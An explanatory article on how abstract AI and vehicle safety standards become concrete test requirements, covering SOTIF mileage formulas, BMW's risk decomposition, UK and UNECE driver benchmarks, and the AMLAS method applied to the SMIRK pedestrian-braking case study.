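# How abstract AI safety standards are turned into concrete evidence requirements

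## What separates a safety standard from the evidence that it has been met?

A safety standard is a published set of requirements that a product, system or organisation must meet to count as safe. Technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write many of these standards. Legislatures and regulators write others into law, and companies sometimes sign voluntary codes that serve a similar purpose. Standards for artificial intelligence rarely name the tests a developer must run. Most set a goal, such as acceptable safety or appropriate accuracy, or require an activity, such as a risk assessment. Someone then has to decide which tests to run and what result is good enough.

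An evidence requirement is a specific test, analysis or record, with a passing result, that a developer or assessor takes as proof of compliance. The interpretive gap is the distance between a standard's wording and the evidence requirements people use to show compliance with it, and it can be wide. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems, such as systems that sort job applicants, to "correctly interpret" the output. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, points out that the article gives no threshold for correct interpretation and no method of checking it. One developer could take this to mean giving overseers a quiz on fifty sample outputs and passing anyone who scores 80%, while another could take it to mean watching them work with the system for a month and counting their mistakes.

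### Prescriptive, goal-based and process standards

A prescriptive standard specifies the required test or design feature and, usually, the passing result. *Ladders* (2018), a rule from OSHA, the US federal workplace-safety agency, requires most ladders to have rungs 10 to 14 inches apart, measured between their centrelines. An inspector with a tape measure can check a ladder in a minute because the rule specifies what to measure, between which points, and which readings pass.

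A goal-based standard states the required outcome and leaves whoever must comply to decide how to achieve it and how to prove they have. Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* obliges every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". A bakery and a shipyard have the same duty under this provision, but they would use quite different evidence to show they had met it.

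A process standard requires certain activities and records without specifying the result they must achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a clear example in detail, the American rules on meat and poultry. Since 1996 a processing firm has had to identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. Federal inspectors may read the firm's plan and records and take their own samples. The firm chooses the limits and does not need approval before it starts work under the plan.

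Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation slightly differently, by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based rules apply to what a firm does, performance-based rules to what results, and management-based rules to how the firm plans. These categories only loosely match the three kinds of standard above. A legal cap on workers' exposure to a chemical is performance-based in their scheme because it leaves the method open, as a goal would, yet it contains a number, as a prescriptive rule does. Such mixtures are normal. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a research paper for the UK government, found that regulators rarely use either approach in pure form and that they attach guidance to goals and exceptions to rules. The ladder rule, for example, has a wider range of spacings for lift shafts and a separate maximum for telecommunication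 towers.

### Five choices that lead to evidence

Getting from a goal or a process to something an inspector could check takes five choices.

1. **What the key term means.** "Safe", "reliable" and "adequate" need definitions that two people would apply in the same way to the same case.
2. **What to measure.** The quantity has to stand for the property that matters, and it needs a unit: per hour, per mile, per person, per attempt.
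3. **How to test it.** The same quantity can come out differently in a simulation, on a test track and in ordinary use.
4. **What result passes.** Somebody has to pick a number or a condition and be able to defend it.
5. **Whether the whole is enough.** A system can pass every test and still harm someone in a way that nobody thought to test.

An acceptance criterion is a choice about what passes. It sets the maximum risk, or the condition a system must meet, for people to treat the system as safe enough. A pass mark on a single test is narrower, and linking it to the acceptance criterion requires a separate argument. For example, a detector's score can't be converted into injuries per year until someone also estimates how often the detector encounters a hazard and what happens when it fails.

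Engineers often set out that argument in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but someone still has to judge how compelling it must be.

When Britain's Civil Aviation Authority drafted goal-based rules for air traffic software, it needed a way to specify how much evidence it wanted, because companies could rely on any of several assurance standards. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) is an insider account of that work. The authority devised five levels of rigour, which rose mainly with the safety importance of the software function. At the higher levels it expected a second, independent argument, partly because a single source of evidence can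 be insufficient. Testing, for example, can convincingly support reliability claims only up to about 100,000 hours between failures, according to the paper. The drafters also believed that novel designs and long chains of subcontractors called for stronger evidence, but they could not find an acceptable way to put that into the published rules. Service providers were to propose the levels, which the regulator would then accept or reject.

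### An invented example: detecting pedestrians

Suppose a standard for driverless cars contains the sentence "the vehicle shall detect pedestrians reliably". The standard, the two developers and all the figures in this example are invented.

The first developer collects video in which people have marked every pedestrian and runs its detector on each frame. The detector must find the pedestrian in 90% of the frames that contain one. The second developer instead requires its detector to succeed in 99% of encounters. An encounter begins when a pedestrian comes within 50 metres of the car, and the detector succeeds if it finds the pedestrian at least once before the car has passed.

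On paper 99% looks stricter than 90%, but the two figures count different things. Take a camera that records ten frames a second on a car travelling at 50 km/h. Five frames last half a second, in which the car covers about seven metres. If each miss is independent of the others, a detector with a 10% miss rate will miss a pedestrian in five given consecutive frames with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

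That is one chance in 100,000, and on this reckoning the 90% pass mark looks generous.

Independence is a poor assumption for video, though. Consecutive frames show almost the same picture, so whatever made the detector miss a pedestrian in one frame, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, is probably still there a tenth of a second later. If the detector has an 80% chance of missing the pedestrian again after each miss, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4.1%. That is about 4,000 times higher than if misses were independent. In the extreme case, where the detector misses a particular tenth of pedestrians in every frame and always detects the rest, the chance is 10%.

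All three detectors score 90% per frame. The table also gives their results over a whole encounter, which lasts 36 frames if the car drives the full 50 metres at that speed.

| How the misses are related | Chance of missing five given frames in a row | Chance of missing all 36 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 80% chance of a further miss after each miss | 4.1% | 0.004% |
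| The same tenth of pedestrians every time | 10% | 10% |

Only the detector in the bottom row fails the second developer's test, which allows 1% of encounters to go wrong. The detector in the middle row passes both tests, but it fails to detect the pedestrian at any point during about one in 24 half-second stretches. Whether that is dangerous depends on how the rest of the car responds to a short gap in detection, which neither test measures.

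Conversely, a detector that found each pedestrian in only one frame out of 36 would score 100% per encounter but about 3% per frame. Its single detection might come when the pedestrian was five metres away, roughly a third of a second before the car arrived. The second developer could fix this by counting only detections that leave time to brake, but would then need to choose a speed, road surface and braking distance.

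So neither requirement is simply stricter than the other, and an official would learn very little from comparing the two percentages. Changing the unit of measurement changed the requirement, even though the sentence in the standard stayed the same. The requirement would also have changed if the developers had disagreed about other choices, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or how much of the footage should come from rainy nights.

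### Why the people who write standards leave so much open

Drafters often choose not to put the unit, the test and the pass mark into the standard, although that is the obvious remedy. Some of their reasons are good.

First, technology changes. Penny and colleagues observe that prescriptive rules record the best engineering practice at the time they were written, and may eventually stop a company from adopting better practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, similarly warns against rigid checklists that go out of date as threats change. But it also recommends replacing a vague duty to "adequately protect" model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) with measurable controls on access to them. Both recommendations are sensible, but following one can make it harder to follow the other.

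Developers also know more than regulators about their own designs. Penny and colleagues argue that the innovator is best placed to make a new design safe, and that a specific rule can shift responsibility away from the owner. If a rule requires a one-metre rail along a cliff edge and somebody falls over the rail, the blame moves to the regulator who wrote the rule, because the owner complied with it. A duty to prevent people from falling keeps the responsibility with the owner.

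The evidence needed also depends on the context. A test that suits a delivery robot on a pavement may be useless for a lorry on a motorway, and a single pass mark for both would be too strict for the robot or too lax for the lorry.

Coglianese and Lazer use these considerations to explain more generally when regulators should use each kind of rule. If the government can measure the outcome cheaply, it can set a required level and let firms decide how to reach it. If firms run similar operations on stable technology, the government can work out a good technical solution once and require every firm to use it. The case for management-based rules is strongest where outcomes are hard to measure and firms differ from each other or change quickly. AI fits that description fairly well. The technology changes quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evaluations of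 the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as limited and lacking in standardisation.

Their argument holds, however, only if the regulator makes sure that firms take the public goal seriously when they plan, and that they carry out the plans. Firms may know best how to reduce a risk, but they do not automatically have a reason to spend money on it or to reveal what they know. Their example of a weak process rule is a Massachusetts law that required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less. The law did not require them to follow the plans, and the public could not see them.

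### Settling the meaning later

When a requirement is left abstract, someone else has to decide later what it requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic analysis of this tradeoff. It uses "standard" in the legal sense of an open-ended command, such as a duty to drive with care, whereas a speed limit is a rule. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to interpret them before acting and a judge has to interpret them again afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a command when they can find out cheaply beforehand what it requires.

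A rule has to be written only once, whereas every firm that has to comply with a standard must interpret it. Precision is therefore most useful where many firms face the same question and the answer will stay valid long enough to be worth writing down. For AI, the second condition is hard to meet. But vagueness also causes problems. Decker reports concerns that smaller firms under goal-based regimes do too much or too little, and that an industry of compliance consultants has grown up around them.

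In safety engineering, the developer is usually the first to interpret a standard. It chooses the definitions, tests and pass marks before release, with its own schedule and budget in mind. An assessor, regulator or court may review those choices later, sometimes only after an accident. By then the developer has built the product around its own interpretation, and switching to a different one is expensive.

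In AI, this interpretation starts from several different kinds of document. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), usually called SOTIF, covers hazards that arise in a vehicle even though nothing has broken, and its users have to turn "the absence of unreasonable risk" into an amount of testing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international process standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The EU AI Act places legal requirements on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, many of them stated as goals. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), or the Code, offers providers of general-purpose models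 a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter leaves developers of the most advanced models to define many of their own risk limits and tests. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish and follow their own safety framework.

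## How does the driving standard SOTIF become a number of test miles?

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards such as a working camera that mistakes a pale lorry for bright sky. It applies to emergency braking systems and to every level of driving automation. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that German rules treat compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. A traditional way to show the absence of unreasonable risk is to drive test cars a long way and count what goes wrong, but the standard lets the developer make most of the choices that determine how far.

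### From scenarios to a validation target

The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the aim as reducing the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. A developer can stage a known scenario, such as a pedestrian against a low sun, on a test track. It must first find the unknown ones, and long-term fleet testing is one method the standard recommends for this.

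A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that makes the system react in a way that contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. Putze and colleagues give the example of sheets of ice on the roof of a lorry. If a car's sensors can barely detect the ice, the car may follow the lorry too closely. If the ice then slides off, the car may swerve and hit a vehicle in the next lane.

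The developer starts by listing hazardous behaviours, such as braking for no reason. It can set a behaviour aside if every resulting hazard is either harmless or generally controllable. For the rest it sets acceptance criteria, searches for triggering conditions, changes the design where necessary and chooses validation targets. An acceptance criterion might be one injury from needless braking per 100 million kilometres. The matching validation target might be 300 million kilometres of driving without such an injury. (Both figures are invented.)

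The standard requires acceptance criteria, a testing strategy and a rationale for the chosen methods and effort, but it doesn't require numbers. Putze and colleagues found that the "shall" statements appear only in short, abstract lists of objectives. The clauses on evaluating hazards, finding triggering conditions and planning tests don't require developers to quantify risk. The formulas and worked figures are examples in the annexes. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard also doesn't set a confidence level, although its example uses 67%. At that level, a system exactly at the limit of acceptable risk would have a one-in-three chance of passing.

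Besides a good average, the developer must show that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The developer therefore cannot offset a known danger to cyclists against a benefit to motorists.

### Choosing an acceptable level of risk

The standard lists several principles from which a developer may derive an acceptance criterion, and it permits others. Each requires different data.

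| Principle | What it requires | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until further reductions are no longer reasonable | Feasibility of further safety measures |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French) | Match the overall safety of a comparable system | Criteria or records of established systems |
| Positive risk balance | Prevent more harm than the system causes | Analysis of the harm prevented and added |
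| Minimal endogenous mortality | Add little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |

A system can satisfy one of these principles and fail another. Suppose human drivers on some road cause 10 serious injuries per billion kilometres, and an automated system already on sale causes 4. A new system that causes 6 has a positive risk balance because it is safer than human drivers, but it fails GAMAB because it is less safe than the existing system. If the developer reduces the figure to 3, the new system passes both. It could still fail ALARP if another sensor costing a few euros would reduce the figure to 2.

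*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises the principles as keeping residual risk no higher than that of a competent human driver "or incumbent system". In this invented example, whether the car with 6 injuries can go on sale depends on the word "or".

### The zero-event formula

Suppose the acceptance criterion is a maximum rate of λ events per mile. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of events in T miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no events is e^(−λT). The developer wants a car that only just reaches the unacceptable rate to have a small chance, 1 − C, of completing the test without an event. C is the confidence level. Setting the two equal gives

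e^(−λT) = 1 − C

and taking logarithms gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must be about three times as long as the average distance between events at the acceptable rate.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

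| Death rate to rule out | Confidence | Deaths allowed in the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate | 95% | 0 | 275 million |
| Human rate | 99% | 0 | 422 million |
| Human rate | 95% | 1 | 435 million |
| Half the human rate | 95% | 0 | 550 million |

If one death is permitted, the equation has an additional term, because the car can pass with either no deaths or one. The equation becomes e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives λT ≈ 4.74 instead of 3.

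A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. A car with half the human death rate would probably still fail a test that allows no deaths over that distance, because it would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths and has only a 22% chance of causing none. Allowing one death raises its chance of passing to 31% but requires 160 million more miles.

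Counting a more common event shortens the test, because the required distance is inversely proportional to the event's rate. If some kind of crash happened 100 times as often as a death, the developer would need 2.75 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in under seven weeks. But the test would only support a conclusion about that kind of crash. To extend the conclusion to deaths, the developer would have to argue that the same share of crashes is fatal for the automated car as for human drivers. That could easily be false for a car that rarely bumps into anything but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian.

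Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has enough data to assess the more common events. The UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) cites the company's research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. At the US average, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so even a fleet with no deaths could not have shown by this method that it matched the human death rate.

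### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on three assumptions, and a developer can break any of them without noticing.

The failure rate has to be constant and the failures independent. But a car may be far more dangerous at dusk than at noon, and a cold night can produce several failures on the same icy stretch.

The test driving also has to resemble the driving customers will do. A fleet that drives mostly on dry motorways collects miles quickly but gathers little evidence about wet city streets. Betschinske and colleagues therefore want a separate argument that the test routes cover the relevant scenarios.

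Finally, the software has to stay the same throughout the test. Small changes can shift a system's behaviour considerably, so earlier miles may not count towards a new version. Few developers could freeze their software for twelve years. Under the plain version of the test, a developer whose car fails late has to start again, because driving on until the average looks better would give an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck.

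The test limits how often an unsafe system would pass, but it doesn't give the probability that a system that passed is safe. To estimate that probability, the developer needs Bayesian statistics, which combine the test results with a starting belief about the failure rate. The required distance depends on that starting belief. If every rate is considered equally likely beforehand, the distance for the human death rate is again 275 million miles. With Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low rates, it is about 176 million. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is an accepted method for including earlier knowledge. That seems sensible, because a statistical convention can otherwise remove 99 million miles of testing.

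### Ways to reduce the mileage

ISO 21448 gives the example of automatic emergency braking, where a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The example divides the total distance driven in ordinary traffic in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between them. It then requires needless braking to be no more frequent than those collisions.

This is cautious in one respect, since most needless braking hurts nobody. An annex shows how to allow for that:

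acceptable rate of braking errors = acceptable rate of harm / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

P₁ is the probability that the error happens where it could cause harm, P₂ the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and P₃ the probability that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose the error is needless braking and the acceptable rate of harm is one injury per 100 million kilometres. When the car brakes needlessly, another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 20% of those, and half the collisions cause an injury. The three probabilities multiply to 1%, so the car may brake needlessly once per million kilometres. To show this at 95% confidence, it must drive 3 million kilometres without braking needlessly, instead of 300 million without causing an injury.

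The reduction in test distance is justified only if the three probabilities are accurate. Putze and colleagues object that the annex treats them as known from field data, when they can depend on the system under test. A car designed for traffic jams has another vehicle close behind it much more often than an ordinary car does. If the true probability of this were 30% instead of 10%, the required distance would triple to 9 million kilometres. The annex also considers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury and the developer has to add up their risks.

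In scenario-based testing, the developer stages an event, such as a pedestrian stepping out at dusk, a thousand times on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. The developer then multiplies the failure rate by how often the event happens on real roads. Importance sampling is a more general version in which the developer tests difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur, then weights each result by the condition's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. If fog makes up 1% of driving and 50% of the test, each result in fog gets a weight of 0.02.

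Both methods need good estimates of how often the conditions occur. Neither can assign a weight to a scenario that nobody has thought of, which is a serious limitation because SOTIF specifically covers unknown hazards. Simulation also requires evidence that simulated sensors produce the same errors as real ones.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it. They rated simulated field testing as mathematically clear but not yet ready for use, though they acknowledged that their ratings were subjective. They also quoted a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a separate document on automated driving, which suggests that cars whose drivers may look away need about as much road testing as current systems whose drivers must keep watching. That much testing would be feasible, but the figure doesn't follow from the formula, which gives an impractical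 distance for the more automated cars.

### Breaking the target into parts

BMW did not rely on mileage alone for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when asked. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method BMW used to develop the system and get it approved.

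A supervised system is easier to test because it can rely on the driver as a fallback, so its acceptable failure rate is higher. For a lane-keeping aid with an attentive driver, that rate might be one failure per 1,000 hours, and about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence. Without the driver as a fallback, the sensors and software have to meet much stricter targets.

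ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, gives no method for calculating those targets. Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes developers have already broken the vehicle-level criterion down into error rates for the AI component. They argue that developers haven't done this for Level 3 and above, because ISO 21448 suggests this breakdown but is vague about how to do it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) adds that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" for parts of a system without defining it.

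BMW's framework begins with a positive risk balance. For each of three injury levels (any injury, severe or fatal, and fatal), it requires

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. Only crashes caused by the system itself count. To illustrate the criterion, the paper supposes that human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable driving. The human rate for severe or fatal injuries is then 150 per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Even with no safety factor, demonstrating that rate directly would take about 20 million hours without such an injury. The death rate would take 300 million hours.

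The next step is to divide the permitted risk among hazardous scenarios. For a sudden event, such as a slower car cutting in, the calculation is

injury rate = scenario rate × P(system reacts wrongly) × P(collision) × P(injury).

Suppose k is 1.5, so the system may cause 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, and the developer allots a tenth of this to cut-ins. Suppose also that a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10 hours, half of all wrong reactions lead to a collision, and 1% of those collisions cause a severe or fatal injury. The system may then react wrongly to at most one in 50,000 dangerous cut-ins. (All these numbers are examples except the human injury rate, which is from the paper.)

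The developer then designs the system with redundant parts and measures each part's errors. In the paper's example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Their estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, because the formula doesn't treat a sensor with no observed misses as perfect. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. If the developer tested only whether the car stopped, supporting the same estimate would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters.

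The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose heavy spray blinded all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. The framework assumes independence only for a first analysis and includes a later step that examines dependence between failures.

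Finally, BMW puts the measured errors into a simulation of the car and its surroundings, adds up the risk over all scenarios and compares the total with the original criterion. A sensitivity analysis shows where a better design or more data would help most, and monitoring continues after release. The approach is more informative than a mileage total because it shows which part needs to improve. But the paper says it gives up some realism in its numbers for clarity, so an outsider can follow the method but can't use the paper to check how safe the car is.

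Other developers don't have an agreed method to compare it with. The standard supplies a common classification of scenarios and a common cycle of analysis, redesign and testing. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on SOTIF published between 2018 and 2023. Their suggestions for future research include how to model scenarios, how to generate test cases from them and how to account for uncertainty in machine-learned perception. According to Betschinske and colleagues, there is also no widely accepted answer to how much testing is needed.

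### The careful and competent driver

Regulators could settle part of this by setting the top-level number themselves, but recent British and UN rules describe a good driver instead.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies whose review led to the Act, had considered two other benchmarks: a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and the average driver. The Department for Transport considers "careful and competent" stricter than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used also covers such drivers, so a test against careful and competent drivers would need a lower λ and more miles.

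The department's draft of June 2026 contains ten principles, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather. It rejects a numerical target for now because British deployments are too small to produce statistically significant results, accident risk varies between types of road, and collision figures arrive too late to help officials decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to require proof of safety from test miles before release, but they don't rule out a numerical goal supported by other evidence.

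The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to the government's press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework.

The vehicle standards forum hosted by the UN commission UNECE has gone further. At its session of 22–26 June 2026, it adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems (UNECE, 2026). The regulation requires safety at least equivalent to that of a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, present a safety case, show that their test environments are credible and monitor vehicles in use. According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026),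 the draft relied on these measures more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Sources differ on when the new rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption, while the Department for Transport, writing before the vote, expected early 2027. The forum also developed a parallel global technical regulation for countries that use a different treaty, including the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country under that treaty starts its own process to adopt the rules and may decline to adopt them if it gives written reasons.

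Officials were still working out what "competent and careful" means in practice when the forum voted. Under a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they interpret and apply the phrase. They could define how such a driver behaves. The Dutch vehicle authority, in an assessment method it is considering for lane-keeping systems, uses a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. Manufacturers could instead compare their cars with crash data from a selected group of human drivers. The proposed guidance allows either approach or a combination, without ranking them.

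## How does a machine-learning assurance method become pass marks for one component?

BMW's method ends with error rates for sensors and software, and in modern cars much of that software is machine-learned. Its behaviour comes from training examples, so an engineer can't read the code to find out how it will respond to a new picture. AMLAS, the University of York's assurance method for such software, specifies which activities developers should carry out and which records they should keep, but whoever applies the method sets the pass marks.

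### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues expect these requirements to come from domain experts or regulation. They suggest basing that risk level on an existing system, existing standards or the views of people who know the setting well. The developer then works through six stages, returning to earlier ones when a later result requires it.

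| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Measurable requirements for the model, with a check that they are valid |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the model | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
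| 4. Learning | Requirements for the model; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Requirements for the model; the model; verification data | Verification results and a log of how the team obtained them |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; system descriptions; operating scenarios | A log of expected errors; results of tests on the whole system |

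The developers train the model on the first data set and test it themselves on the second. They never see the third, the verification data, which a team collects to try to make the model fail.

Each stage also produces an argument. AMLAS supplies a template for it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of showing safety arguments as linked boxes of claims, reasons and evidence. The top claim in the data template is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. It is supported by the claims that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible and that the data sets meet them. The developer fills in the details, attaches the logs and validation results, and explains why it considered the types of data requirement it did. The completed templates from all six stages form the component's safety case.

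The guidance uses the word "sufficient" throughout. The developer has to argue that its development process was sufficient, that the verification team was sufficiently independent, that the tests covered a sufficient range of inputs, that any simulator sufficiently represents the real system, and that the finished system monitors errors sufficiently. The guidance doesn't define a threshold for any of these. It requires at least one verification activity for each safety requirement, and it advises making the verifiers' independence proportionate to how critical the model is.

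A road-sign example shows why a required amount of coverage would be hard to set. Combining 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, so the developer has to identify the gaps and explain why they are not a problem. A developer could write such an explanation whether it had covered 90% of the combinations or 30%.

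The guidance gives pass marks only in examples, which it says are there for clarification. One example requires a component to identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Another sets a requirement of 80% for a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car.

The method mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. AMLAS-RL, a later adaptation, extends the staged argument to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, without a fixed set of labelled examples to check.

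### SMIRK's requirements and where the numbers came from

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied the whole of AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and published the safety case, code and data. They believe this was the first complete application of AMLAS by people who hadn't developed it.

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the team calls the safety cage, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. If the object passes both checks and a few common-sense rules, the car brakes at full power. The operating conditions are deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

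At the system level, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a hazard workshop, the team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but controllable, because the driver can still brake. It rated needless braking as severe and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The team therefore wrote one requirement to find pedestrians and another to reject unfamiliar objects, then added six numerical requirements for the component that recognises pedestrians.

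| What the team measured | Pass mark | Origin of the number | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | 93% | The example in AMLAS | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | Inspired by a 2019 paper | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | Inspired by the same 2019 paper | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with no more than one miss, within 80 m | 99% | Adapted from a 2020 study of pedestrian crossings | 97.7% |
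| Error in a pedestrian's position within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Adapted from the same 2020 study | 12.8 cm at worst |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | Effect on braking distance | About 19 a second at worst |

Four further requirements are not numerical. The component must work in every situation within the operating conditions, and it must recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance.

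Only the processing speed and the four-second trigger have a basis in vehicle physics. The team took the trigger from an earlier research system and then checked it against braking distances. A car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds, while hard braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 24 metres, so the trigger leaves plenty of room to stop. At ten images a second, the car moves just under two metres between images, and doubling the processing speed would cut that distance by about one metre.

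The 93% has no comparable basis. Borg and colleagues took it from the AMLAS example and tried it out in a feasibility analysis and later in testing. Those trials could show that SMIRK was able to reach 93%, but the team had no acceptable injury rate against which to judge whether 93% was safe.

Other numbers came from the team's own judgement. The network draws a box around each pedestrian, and the team counted a detection as correct if the overlap between that box and the true one was at least half of the area they covered together. The team chose this threshold after discussing sample pictures. For objects closer than 10 metres, it also turned off the network that rejects unfamiliar images, which was unreliable at that range.

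The team also had to define "accuracy". They divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3% on the verification data within 80 metres. It would have failed if more than 7% of the images had contained no pedestrian.

### What SMIRK's test results show

All the images came from the simulator. Eight human figures each moved through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and five simple shapes, such as cones, stood in for objects that should not trigger braking. The developers trained the model on images of two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The verification data was 208,884 images of a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker and two of the shapes. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification.

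On its own, the detector made false detections in 0.21% of images, twice the permitted rate. The safety cage cut this to 0.015%, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, missed pedestrians rose nearly 18-fold, from 165 to 2,927. Both counts are within the 7% limit for misses, so the component passed.

The results for separate groups show who those pedestrians were. The figures below cover all distances, and the groups overlap.

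| Group | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Walking pedestrians | 145,866 | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| Running pedestrians | 56,846 | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Pedestrians partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

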